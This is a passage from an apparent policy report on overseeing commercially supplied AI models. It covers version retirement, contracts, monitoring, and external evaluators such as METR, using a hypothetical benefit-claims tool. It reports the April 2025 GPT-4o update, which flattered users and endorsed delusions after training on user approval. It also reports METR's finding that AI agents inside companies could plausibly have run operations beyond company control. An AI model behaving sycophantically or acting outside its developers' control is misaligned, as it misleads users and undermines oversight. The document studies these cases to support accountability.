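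**Versions.** A customer can ask for a model with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and keep using that version until OpenAI shuts it down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires shorter notice. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027, without giving a reason in its list for the shorter notice. When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers also lose any fine-tuned versions of it, which they have trained further on their own examples. If Company B had spent a year adapting GPT-4.1 to benefit claims, it would have to start again on another model. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep a model for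 longer.

The notices can be hard to interpret. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who used a dated version of GPT-5 mini every day asked whether only that version was ending or the whole family. The email had listed only dated versions and given a shutdown date of 10 December 2026. OpenAI's list shows both the dated version and the general name ending on 11 December.

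The end date also depends on the seller. According to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a service that tracks such notices, Microsoft planned to start upgrading its standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026 and to retire them at the end of the month. OpenAI's own customers could keep using GPT-4o for about nine more months. If Company B had bought the model from Microsoft on those terms, the overnight replacement at the start of this section could have been scheduled.

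**Restrictions.** The policy text in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* allows Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to slow down, suspend or end the access of a customer who breaks its rules, and in some cases to block or modify the model's output. How much choice customers have over filters varies by vendor. In Ansari's survey, Amazon sold a filter that customers could configure, OpenAI offered a free one that customers had to call separately, Google let customers set thresholds for four kinds of harmful content, and Anthropic ran its filters on its own side. Company B would therefore have to rebuild the filtering in its tool if it changed supplier.

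Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules or if there is a security emergency. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer, but may suspend the service first where necessary. The customer's main protection against unwelcome changes is a right to leave. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of leaving. That is little time to find out whether a new version treats claimants worse, and the right may not apply if the service can do as much as before but makes different mistakes.

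Under the same contract, the customer alone is responsible for judging whether the outputs are accurate and suitable. OpenAI does not promise to correct defects, and it limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If Company B had paid €300,000 in that period and a faulty version cost it €2 million, it could normally recover at most €300,000. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which it updated on 13 November 2026, override the main contract wherever the two conflict, so a lawyer who read only the main contract could miss the rule that applies.

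These limits also affect customers further down the supply chain. The authority could ask Company B for a year's notice of any model change, and Company B might well agree in order to win the contract. But if Company A promises only six months' notice, Company B is making a promise it cannot keep without finding another model.

### Rules that a platform adds

Company B may also buy Company A's model from a cloud platform, a service that rents out computers and sells access to several companies' models. The platform then has its own rules. Ansari gives two examples from Google's platform, which sells access to Anthropic's Claude models. Google checks images sent to Claude models for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own checks. For certain powerful Claude models, it also keeps logs of requests and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own policy on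 keeping data.

Ansari concludes that a customer who reads only the model maker's rules does not know all the rules that apply. The deployer cannot configure the added rules or appeal their results. The same request may succeed on one platform and fail on another.

A second check makes sense, particularly for child abuse material, and a regulator may welcome one that the model's maker cannot turn off. But the platform might wrongly block a doctor's photograph of a child's skin condition, included in a disability claim at the benefit office. The caseworker might then see only that the tool had returned no assessment. She could decide the claim by hand, but neither she nor Company B could change the filter, so the next such claim might fail in the same way. Ansari documents the rules but not how often they lead to errors, so this may be rare.

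### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a provider releasing a faulty version and then reversing it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). "Sycophancy" here means telling users what they want to hear.

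OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, the company trains the model further on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

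For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to rate answers that agree with them highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

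The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model, and a flattering model can harm a user who has no bad intentions.
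- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not report sycophancy as such. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

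Users noticed the problem quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and even of support for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem immediately. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were to follow later that day.

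ChatGPT's users could complain or stop using it, but only OpenAI could reverse the update. Businesses that kept to a specific dated version of GPT-4o through the API should have avoided the problem, because OpenAI had changed the version in ChatGPT. Company B would likewise have been safe if it had kept to a dated version, but exposed if it had let Company A choose the version.

This is largely OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot check the test results or see who argued for what, but it is unusually frank. Willison (2025), an outside developer who had found the company's first statement "relatively thin", compared the fuller one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates.

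### Commercial interest and central correction

A critic of company control could point out that the company in this story had a financial interest in pleasing its users, gave their approval more weight in training, and then let that approval outweigh its own experts' doubts. Cobbe and colleagues argue more generally that providers use contracts and APIs to keep control over their technology while accepting as little responsibility as possible for what it does. Balayn and Gürses add that a provider trying to save money on data could cause errors for thousands of deployers who had no part in the decision. They also observe that Google Analytics, which over 300 million websites use to count their visitors, helps Google track people for its advertising.

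The GPT-4o case does not prove that money caused the mistake. A thumbs-up suggests that a customer may come back, but it is also reasonable evidence that an answer helped, and a charity could have misread the same trial. The critic has a stronger case about who had a say. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a few people inside one company chose the default personality for all of them.

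Commercial interest also helped to end the problem, since a company that depends on its users has reason to act when many of them complain. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back because some paying users objected, and then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Benefit claimants have no such influence because they do not pay Company A or Company B, and a wrong refusal saves the authority money, at least until someone appeals. Commercial pressure will therefore correct a fault that annoys paying customers sooner than one that harms claimants.

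The case for company control is that OpenAI found the fault and undid most of it within about five days of the start of the release, and no user had to install anything. If two hundred authorities had each been running their own copy of a faulty open-weight model, two hundred technical teams would have had to notice the fault, agree on its cause and replace the model. But central control had also exposed everyone to the fault within about a day.

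Pooled results can reveal a bad update as well as a rare fault. Suppose a new version doubles the benefit tool's error rate from 1% to 2%, and caseworkers flag 60% of wrong assessments and 5% of right ones, as in the earlier example. One authority's flags would rise from about 56 a day to about 61, but chance can easily move that number by seven from day to day, so the rise would not stand out. Across all two hundred authorities, flags would rise from about 11,100 to about 12,200, while chance would typically move the total by only about 100. Anyone who could see all the flags would know on the first day that something had changed.

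But Company A does not see the flags. Company B may see them, but only Company A can change the benefit tool's model. OpenAI could act quickly over GPT-4o partly because it owned both the model and ChatGPT, so complaints reached the company that could fix the fault. The benefit tool's fault is also less visible, because a claimant sees only a refusal letter, whereas people can recognise flattery in a conversation and post it online. Central correction is still an advantage, but here it depends on Company B collecting the evidence and Company A taking one customer's complaint seriously.

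Company B's best protection against a bad update is to fix the version it uses, but this also delays good updates. Suppose a fault in that version causes 500 wrong refusals each working day across the authorities, and Company A releases a version that corrects it. If Company B tests the new version for three weeks before switching, the old one will wrongly refuse another 7,500 claims. If it switches at once, the authorities get the correction along with any new faults that Company A's tests missed.

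## Who oversees the companies

Company B can test a new version of the model before switching to it, but it cannot see how Company A decided the version was ready. For example, the public learned of the expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update only because OpenAI later described them. An outsider with access to the company could have questioned the decision at the time. But outsiders can be careless or ill-informed too, and some depend on the company they are supposed to check.

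### Overseers who need overseeing

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the evidence that overseers are unreliable. They may lack competence or be rewarded for the wrong things. He argues that institutions should plan for these failings, as democracies already do with officials. Voters appoint a government for only a few years, courts can overrule it, and it has to explain itself to a parliament. These checks give people better reason to trust ministers, without assuming that ministers are dishonest.

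Laux draws six principles from democratic theory. For the benefit tool, they might mean the following:

- Justification: the authority explains why it needs the tool and why it thinks a caseworker's check is enough.
- Periodical mandates: a reviewer's appointment lapses after two years unless somebody renews it.
- Collective decisions: more than one person reviews a sample of refusals.
- Limited competence of institutions: the team that bought the tool does not also judge whether it works.
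- Justiciability and accountability: claimants can challenge a decision before an independent body, and overseers answer for what they approved.
- Transparency: the authority publishes how often caseworkers override the tool, and why.

Laux makes a normative argument and does not test whether overseers who follow these principles catch more errors. Extra checks also cost money, and two people who share a task may each leave it to the other. Laux is concerned mainly with people who oversee a system under the AI Act, but the principles extend easily to outsiders who check a company. How far an arrangement satisfies them depends largely on what the outsider can see, what it may publish, who appoints and pays it, and whether it can stop anything.

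### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see little more than the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams used their own methods to evaluate early versions of models before release, beginning with GPT-4. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did several of these evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". That was fair, because testing a finished model shows what it can do but not how the company trains it, monitors it or decides to release it.

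Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations outside the companies' control, though not very robust ones.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". It said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators therefore see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who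 get company equipment and office space.

The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives more of the terms. The team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

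The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews for the assessment.

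The assessment gives METR's main conclusions, but METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, which is a broader right than the October terms suggest. This may be because the work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced those terms.

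METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Outsiders who had only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

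Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

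Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence that friendly relations have not silenced it. His point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor is there because the law requires it, and can order changes. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and can only persuade or publish. (In one respect METR is better placed, since bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential.)

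OpenAI announced its own version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four assessors fits Laux's preference for collective decisions, since one careless assessor matters less. It may also leave gaps. If one assessor studies how OpenAI trains its models and another studies how it monitors them, a fault in the handover between OpenAI's training and monitoring teams may fall outside both scopes. Delays are a particular problem for deployers, because they may have only three to six months before the model shuts down.

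All of this depends on the companies' consent, as do the commitments the US government has obtained. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on dates. By 31 December they will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By then they are also to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

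The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise without receiving a report for a year. The published commitments set deadlines for hiring but grant no rights to see or publish anything, and each company chooses and hires its own auditor. The administration's task force has told AI companies to report incidents to it, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies, although many deployers buy models through their cloud platforms.

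### What the companies tell everyone

People without an invitation have to rely on what companies publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough about its flagship model. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

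The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. Companies disclosed far more about the terms on which they release a model than about what happens afterwards. On the release process and on acceptable-use policies, the average was 69%. The scores for the period after release were much lower, as these examples show:

| | Usage data (5 indicators) | Impact (7 indicators) | Monitoring after release (7 indicators) |
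|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 companies | 25% | 29% | 43% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The usage indicators cover how much people use the model, where and for what. No company gave detailed figures for the amount of use. The impact indicators cover the main products built on the model, its largest business customers and its five largest government contracts. A member of parliament who wanted to know which public services depend on Company A would need this information. The monitoring indicators include whether the company reports security and misuse incidents and whether it promises not to sue outside researchers who test its models in good faith.

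A high score shows that a company has disclosed something, but not that it has behaved well, and not always that it knows much. Wan and colleagues generally gave the point to a developer that admitted it lacked some information and named the party that held it. IBM and Writer, two of the top scorers, said that they lacked information from deployers about how people used their models. If Company A said the same about the benefit tool, it could earn the point without the public learning anything about the claims.

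The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall is difficult to interpret because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The index also had a conflict of interest of its own when one of its authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final before he started, he then left the project, and a co-author reviewed his contributions. Laux would presumably approve of these steps, though a reviewer from outside the team would have been a stronger check.

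### Suppliers that a whole sector depends on

Finance has the closest existing model for supervising a company on which thousands of others rely. European banks run much of their work on a few technology suppliers, and supervisors who could inspect only the banks learned little about those suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical. They consider how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. These criteria nearly provide the threshold that is missing from Star and Ruhleder's account of infrastructure.

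In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which had 19 companies: Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. The list included Accenture, which Anthropic uses as an evaluator, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

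One authority leads the oversight of each company. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and require reports on what the company has done to fix a problem. If the company refuses, it faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the penalty is at most €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

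The lead authority cannot fine a company for rejecting its advice. It issues recommendations, for instance on security or subcontracting, and the company has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. The authority can then make an inadequate explanation public. As a last resort, national supervisors can put pressure on the company through its customers, by ordering banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. The company pays fees for its oversight but can't choose or dismiss its overseer.

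Britain's equivalent, in force since January 2025, gives regulators more direct power. Once the Treasury designates a firm as a "critical third party", the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can order it to do or not do something, publicly censure it, and restrict or ban its services to financial firms. But a year later the Treasury had not designated any firms. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on.

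The arrangements compare as follows.

| Outsider | Sees | May publish | Appointed and paid by | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Its findings, after redactions | Anthropic invites it; METR takes no payment | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What each agreement covers | Their findings, after redactions and possible delay | OpenAI selects them | Nothing |
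| Auditors under the US accord | Whatever each company agrees to | Whatever each company agrees to | The company hires them | Nothing under the accord itself |
| Transparency Index | Public information and companies' answers | Everything it finds | The researchers select themselves | Nothing |
| EU financial supervisors | Documents, staff and premises, by legal right | Little, apart from naming companies that reject advice without good reason | The law appoints them; the supplier pays fees | Banks' use of the service, through national supervisors |
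| UK financial regulators | Information they require by law | Public censure | The law appoints them | The firm's services to the financial sector |

The supervisors have broad powers to give orders, which the evaluators lack, but they can tell the public much less. They also may not use their powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the US Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its staff had identified serious weaknesses but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. This supports Laux's view that overseers need overseers. The Federal Reserve published the review, so the public could judge the supervisors, but only after the bank had failed.

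The approach used in finance would only partly suit the benefit tool. DORA is concerned with keeping services secure and running, but a model may misread tenancy agreements without ever going offline. DORA also protects the financial system. If enough banks relied on Company A's model, supervisors might inspect Company A on the banks' behalf, but wrongly refused benefit claims would be outside their remit.

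A supervisor for public services with similar rights of access could compare Company B's record of caseworkers' flags with Company A's record of changes to the model. It could then trace a sudden jump in flags to a particular update, which neither company can do alone. The AI Act gives regulators other powers, including some to order a system's withdrawal, but no law requires anyone to monitor the two companies together in this way for benefit claims.

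### Who decides whether to use a system at all

Even a supervisor with all these powers would normally not question the authority's decision to use the tool. Under Ben Green's proposal, an agency must justify using an algorithm, including any human oversight it relies on. That justification needs democratic review and approval before the agency may adopt the algorithm.

The case for oversight by an elected council is strongest where people cannot go elsewhere, such as when they claim benefits, because the council is the only body involved that claimants can help vote out. Company B wants to sell the tool, the head of service wants to clear a backlog, and the caseworker was not consulted.

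Some places have put surveillance technology under democratic control. In 2019 San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors banned city departments from using facial recognition and required its own approval for other surveillance technology. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the rule for the police, who may now start using new surveillance technology and seek approval within a year. Democratic control therefore doesn't always mean tighter control.

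Councillors can oversee the tool even though few of them could evaluate a language model. Experts can estimate that it will get about 2,500 assessments a year wrong at one authority and settle the rest two weeks sooner. Councillors can then decide whether that exchange is acceptable and whose claims should be exposed to the errors, since these are not technical questions. Their lack of expertise is still a risk, because they might ban a useful tool after one bad headline or approve a harmful one after a good demonstration. The risk is more serious if the council's only expert works for Company B, which is a reason to pay for independent advice.

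Speed is a harder problem, because a council that voted on every version of the model would always be behind, and if the tool is good, claimants would wait longer while the council debated. It could instead approve a use with conditions, such as a maximum error rate and an expiry date, and let officials choose the version. This is Laux's periodical mandate applied to a system. It works only if the council could refuse renewal after the two years. By then the authority may have cut the staff who assessed claims by hand, and the vote will be a formality unless the first approval also required the authority to keep some of them.

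Companies also object that public scrutiny would expose trade secrets. Inspectors can read secret documents in confidence, as DORA's do, but the council then has to trust a summary, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment do. A Texas case suggests that a public body can instead let the company keep its secrets and decline to buy a product that it cannot explain to the people it affects. The Houston school district scored its teachers with a private company's secret algorithm, and the teachers sued because they could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge wrote that if such secrecy denies people a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

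A vote can still fail to protect the people who claim a benefit, because most voters never claim it and may prefer a cheap tool to an accurate one. So claimants also need rights that a majority cannot vote away, such as the right to appeal to someone independent of both the council and the tool.

Each council also decides only for itself, so if one of the two hundred rejects the tool, Company B loses only 0.5% of its customers. Councils that bought jointly could insist on published error rates and an evaluator they choose, and a parliament could require both by law. In either case, Company A would still decide what to train and when to release it.

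## Monitoring after release

A council can approve the benefit tool on condition that it gets no more than 1% of claims wrong, but the condition has little effect unless somebody measures the error rate. A wrong refusal looks like any other refusal on the screen. People have to gather evidence while the tool is running, notice if the tool gets worse, and tell someone who can act.

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as continually comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Oversight also needs someone who can intervene. If an analyst at Company B reports that refusals are rising in every authority but nobody has to respond, the harm will continue while she records it.

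### From a signal to a decision

A signal is any observation that may point to a fault, such as the number of assessments that caseworkers flag in a day. The threshold, set in advance, is how large the signal must be before anyone investigates. A reviewer then determines whether the tool is at fault and, if so, escalates to a person with the authority to act.

For the benefit tool, the rule could be that if caseworkers flag more than 70 claims in a day, two senior colleagues reread 50 of that day's refusals by the following evening. If three or more are wrong, the head of service decides within a day whether to go on using the tool. The rule names the head of service because, with two hundred authorities and two companies involved, everyone could otherwise assume that somebody else had reported the problem.

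A lower threshold catches problems sooner but raises more false alarms. At the invented rates used earlier, caseworkers at one authority flag about 56 claims on an ordinary day, and about 61 if the tool's error rate doubles to 2%. A threshold of 70 would give the authority a false alarm about once in 45 working days and catch the doubling in about nine days, on average. A threshold of 77 would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, but catching the doubling would take nearly 60 days, and by then the tool would have got almost 600 more claims wrong there. If all two hundred authorities chose the lower threshold, Company B could expect four or five false alarms every day.

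Organisations also set thresholds to decide which individual cases a person reviews. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who build or run AI systems and drew diagrams of 20 systems in use. They describe "conditionally autonomous" AI, in which the system's output is sometimes final and otherwise goes to a person. In their example, a social media platform automatically removes a post if the model is confident enough that it breaks the rules. A moderator reads the less certain cases, and a second moderator must agree before one of those posts is removed. This saves a lot of reading, but because the threshold relies on the model's own confidence, nobody sees its confident mistakes. The interviews show how organisations arrange such checks but don't measure how many errors the checks catch.

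### Where the signals come from

Logs record each request and answer, usually with the time and model version. They help reconstruct events once somebody suspects a fault. But a log does not show whether an answer was right, and a provider may delete it after 30 days, long before a claimant's appeal is over.

Drift measures compare recent cases with older ones. An analyst might track changes in the share of claims the tool refuses or in the average length of the documents it receives. A change is not necessarily an error, since refusals also rise when parliament tightens the rules. Drift measures can also miss errors present from the start. If the tool has misread foster-care allowances since its first day, the measure stays flat.

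People who complain know things that are missing from the records, such as that the rent really was €900. But many people never complain, because they don't know that software assessed their claim or because they assume the refusal was correct. A family that is overpaid has little reason to report it, so complaints also make a tool seem to err mostly by underpaying.

To estimate the error rate, an authority can have staff decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the tool's answer. This is slow, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. At a 1% error rate, a weekly sample of 100 claims contains one error on average, and in more than a third of weeks it contains none.

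Automated judges are language models that grade another model's outputs. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends using them to screen large numbers of outputs cheaply, with people reviewing the cases the judges flag. People also have to "audit the auditor" by regularly comparing the judge's grades with their own. If the judge shares a weakness with the model it is grading, as language models often do, it will pass refusals that were wrong, and the short list of flagged cases will falsely reassure reviewers. The comparison should therefore include cases that the judge passed.

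Kellogg and colleagues also suggest tracking how often staff accept or edit the outputs. This takes almost no effort, but the figure is ambiguous. If caseworkers accept 99% of assessments, the tool may be excellent, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the assessments.

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened. Several public databases collect them, and Jorgensen and colleagues call these databases "inherently reactive" because they show where safeguards failed but not how working safeguards are set up. Entries vary in seriousness. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes about four hours in which users could not upload files, with no harm beyond inconvenience. AI generated the entry's summary from a news article. A wrongly refused benefit claim would rarely reach the news,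 so a count of entries reflects what journalists cover more than how often AI systems do harm.

### How long it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose the tool makes a particularly damaging mistake once in 100,000 claims, such as treating a foster child's allowance as income and stopping all of a family's money. If each claim independently has the same small probability p of this mistake, the chance of at least one case in n claims is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In this example, it would take about 300,000 claims.

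| Working days needed for a 95% chance of | One authority | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one case | 300 | 1.5 |
| At least three cases | 630 | just over 3 |
| At least one complaint, if one affected family in ten complains | 3,000 | 15 |

One authority would need more than a year to be reasonably sure of seeing the fault once, and a single case could easily be mistaken for a caseworker's error. Three cases begin to look like a pattern, but one authority might take two and a half years to see that many. Meanwhile, the tool would be harming two families across the country every working day, or about 500 a year. The shorter times in the right-hand column assume that some person or organisation receives all the reports and recognises them as the same fault.

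The calculation also shows that an authority can conclude little from an absence of cases. After a year and 250,000 claims without a case, it can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs less than about once in 83,000 claims. Sampling would hardly help, because reviewers who spent five minutes on each claim would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000.

Real faults often cluster instead of occurring at random. If the tool mishandles one city's foster-care letters, that city's caseworkers may see a dozen cases in a month while caseworkers elsewhere see none. The city's caseworkers would be best placed to notice the problem, and other authorities would have no evidence of it until a family moved to their area or the city told them.

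### What stops organisations pooling their reports

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle. A claim contains details of someone's health, family and debts, which the authority collected to decide about a benefit. The authority's lawyers may reasonably refuse to send whole files to Company B, let alone to Company A. Company B may also treat its error rates as a trade secret, particularly if a rival is bidding for the same contracts.

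Duties can also be unclear, and each party could honestly think that monitoring was somebody else's job. The authority may believe that Company B watches for faults across all its customers, and Company B may believe that Company A tests the model. Company A may point to a contract that makes the customer responsible for judging the outputs.

Even if everyone shared their reports, people might not notice that several describe the same problem. One authority files the foster-care mistake under "income error", another under "missing document", and a third under "complaint upheld". A search of the combined records for any one of these labels will find only some of the reports about it, mixed with hundreds of unrelated cases.

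Kellogg and colleagues propose a "monitoring commons" for hospitals, in which institutions would have to document and log their use of language models in the same way, but would not have to share patients' data or their models. They point to MedLog, a protocol for logging each use of AI in clinical care, as a start. Local authorities could do something similar by sending Company B only a date, a model version, an agreed fault code and a count. These records would be enough to show that foster-care errors had jumped after an update. They might still identify a family in a village with one foster home, so the scheme would need some way to protect families when counts are very small.

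### Monitoring a capability instead of a task

The hospitals' commons is the last part of a larger proposal by Kellogg and colleagues, which begins with the difference between older medical software and language models. A program that predicts sepsis learns one task from one group of patients' records, so its users can expect it to get worse as the patients change. A general language model did not learn that task from that group, so the same decline is not inevitable. Its performance varies for other reasons, such as the wording of its instructions, new medical knowledge, and where and how people use it.

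Hospitals also use the same model for many tasks that draw on the same abilities. Kellogg and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor the shared ability, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately. Put in order, their advice comes to this:

1. List every use of each language model, including those that staff have set up privately, and group them by capability. The paper has eight groups, among them summarising, extracting information, translating and answering clinical questions.
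2. Choose what to measure for each capability. The options include factual accuracy, differences between groups of patients, how often staff edit the output, and cost.
3. Decide how often to measure and what result should trigger a review.
4. Screen the outputs automatically, and have people review the flagged cases.
5. Make a named person responsible for finding the cause, and test the suspected fault on stored examples from every task that uses the capability.
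6. Fix the instructions, the connected software or the staff training before trying to change the model, and then check related models for the same weakness.

In one example, an imaginary hospital uses a single model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded consultations and write discharge instructions for patients. Staff occasionally flag missing information in each task, but too rarely to attract attention. When the hospital combines the flags from all three tasks, it finds that the model leaves out information whenever its input exceeds a certain length. Adding a step that shortens long inputs solves the problem for all three. In a second example, a rare word fragment, repeated many times in one patient's notes, triggers biased language. The hospital confirms the fault in simulations and adds a filter to every summarising task, including those where the fault has not yet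 caused problems.

Grouping tasks can make a fault easier to detect. Suppose each of three tasks normally produces five omissions a week, and a fault raises this to nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more in about 7% of ordinary weeks, so a manager who watched one task might well dismiss the increase. Across all three tasks, omissions rise from 15 to 27. Chance alone would produce 27 or more in only about 0.3% of weeks.

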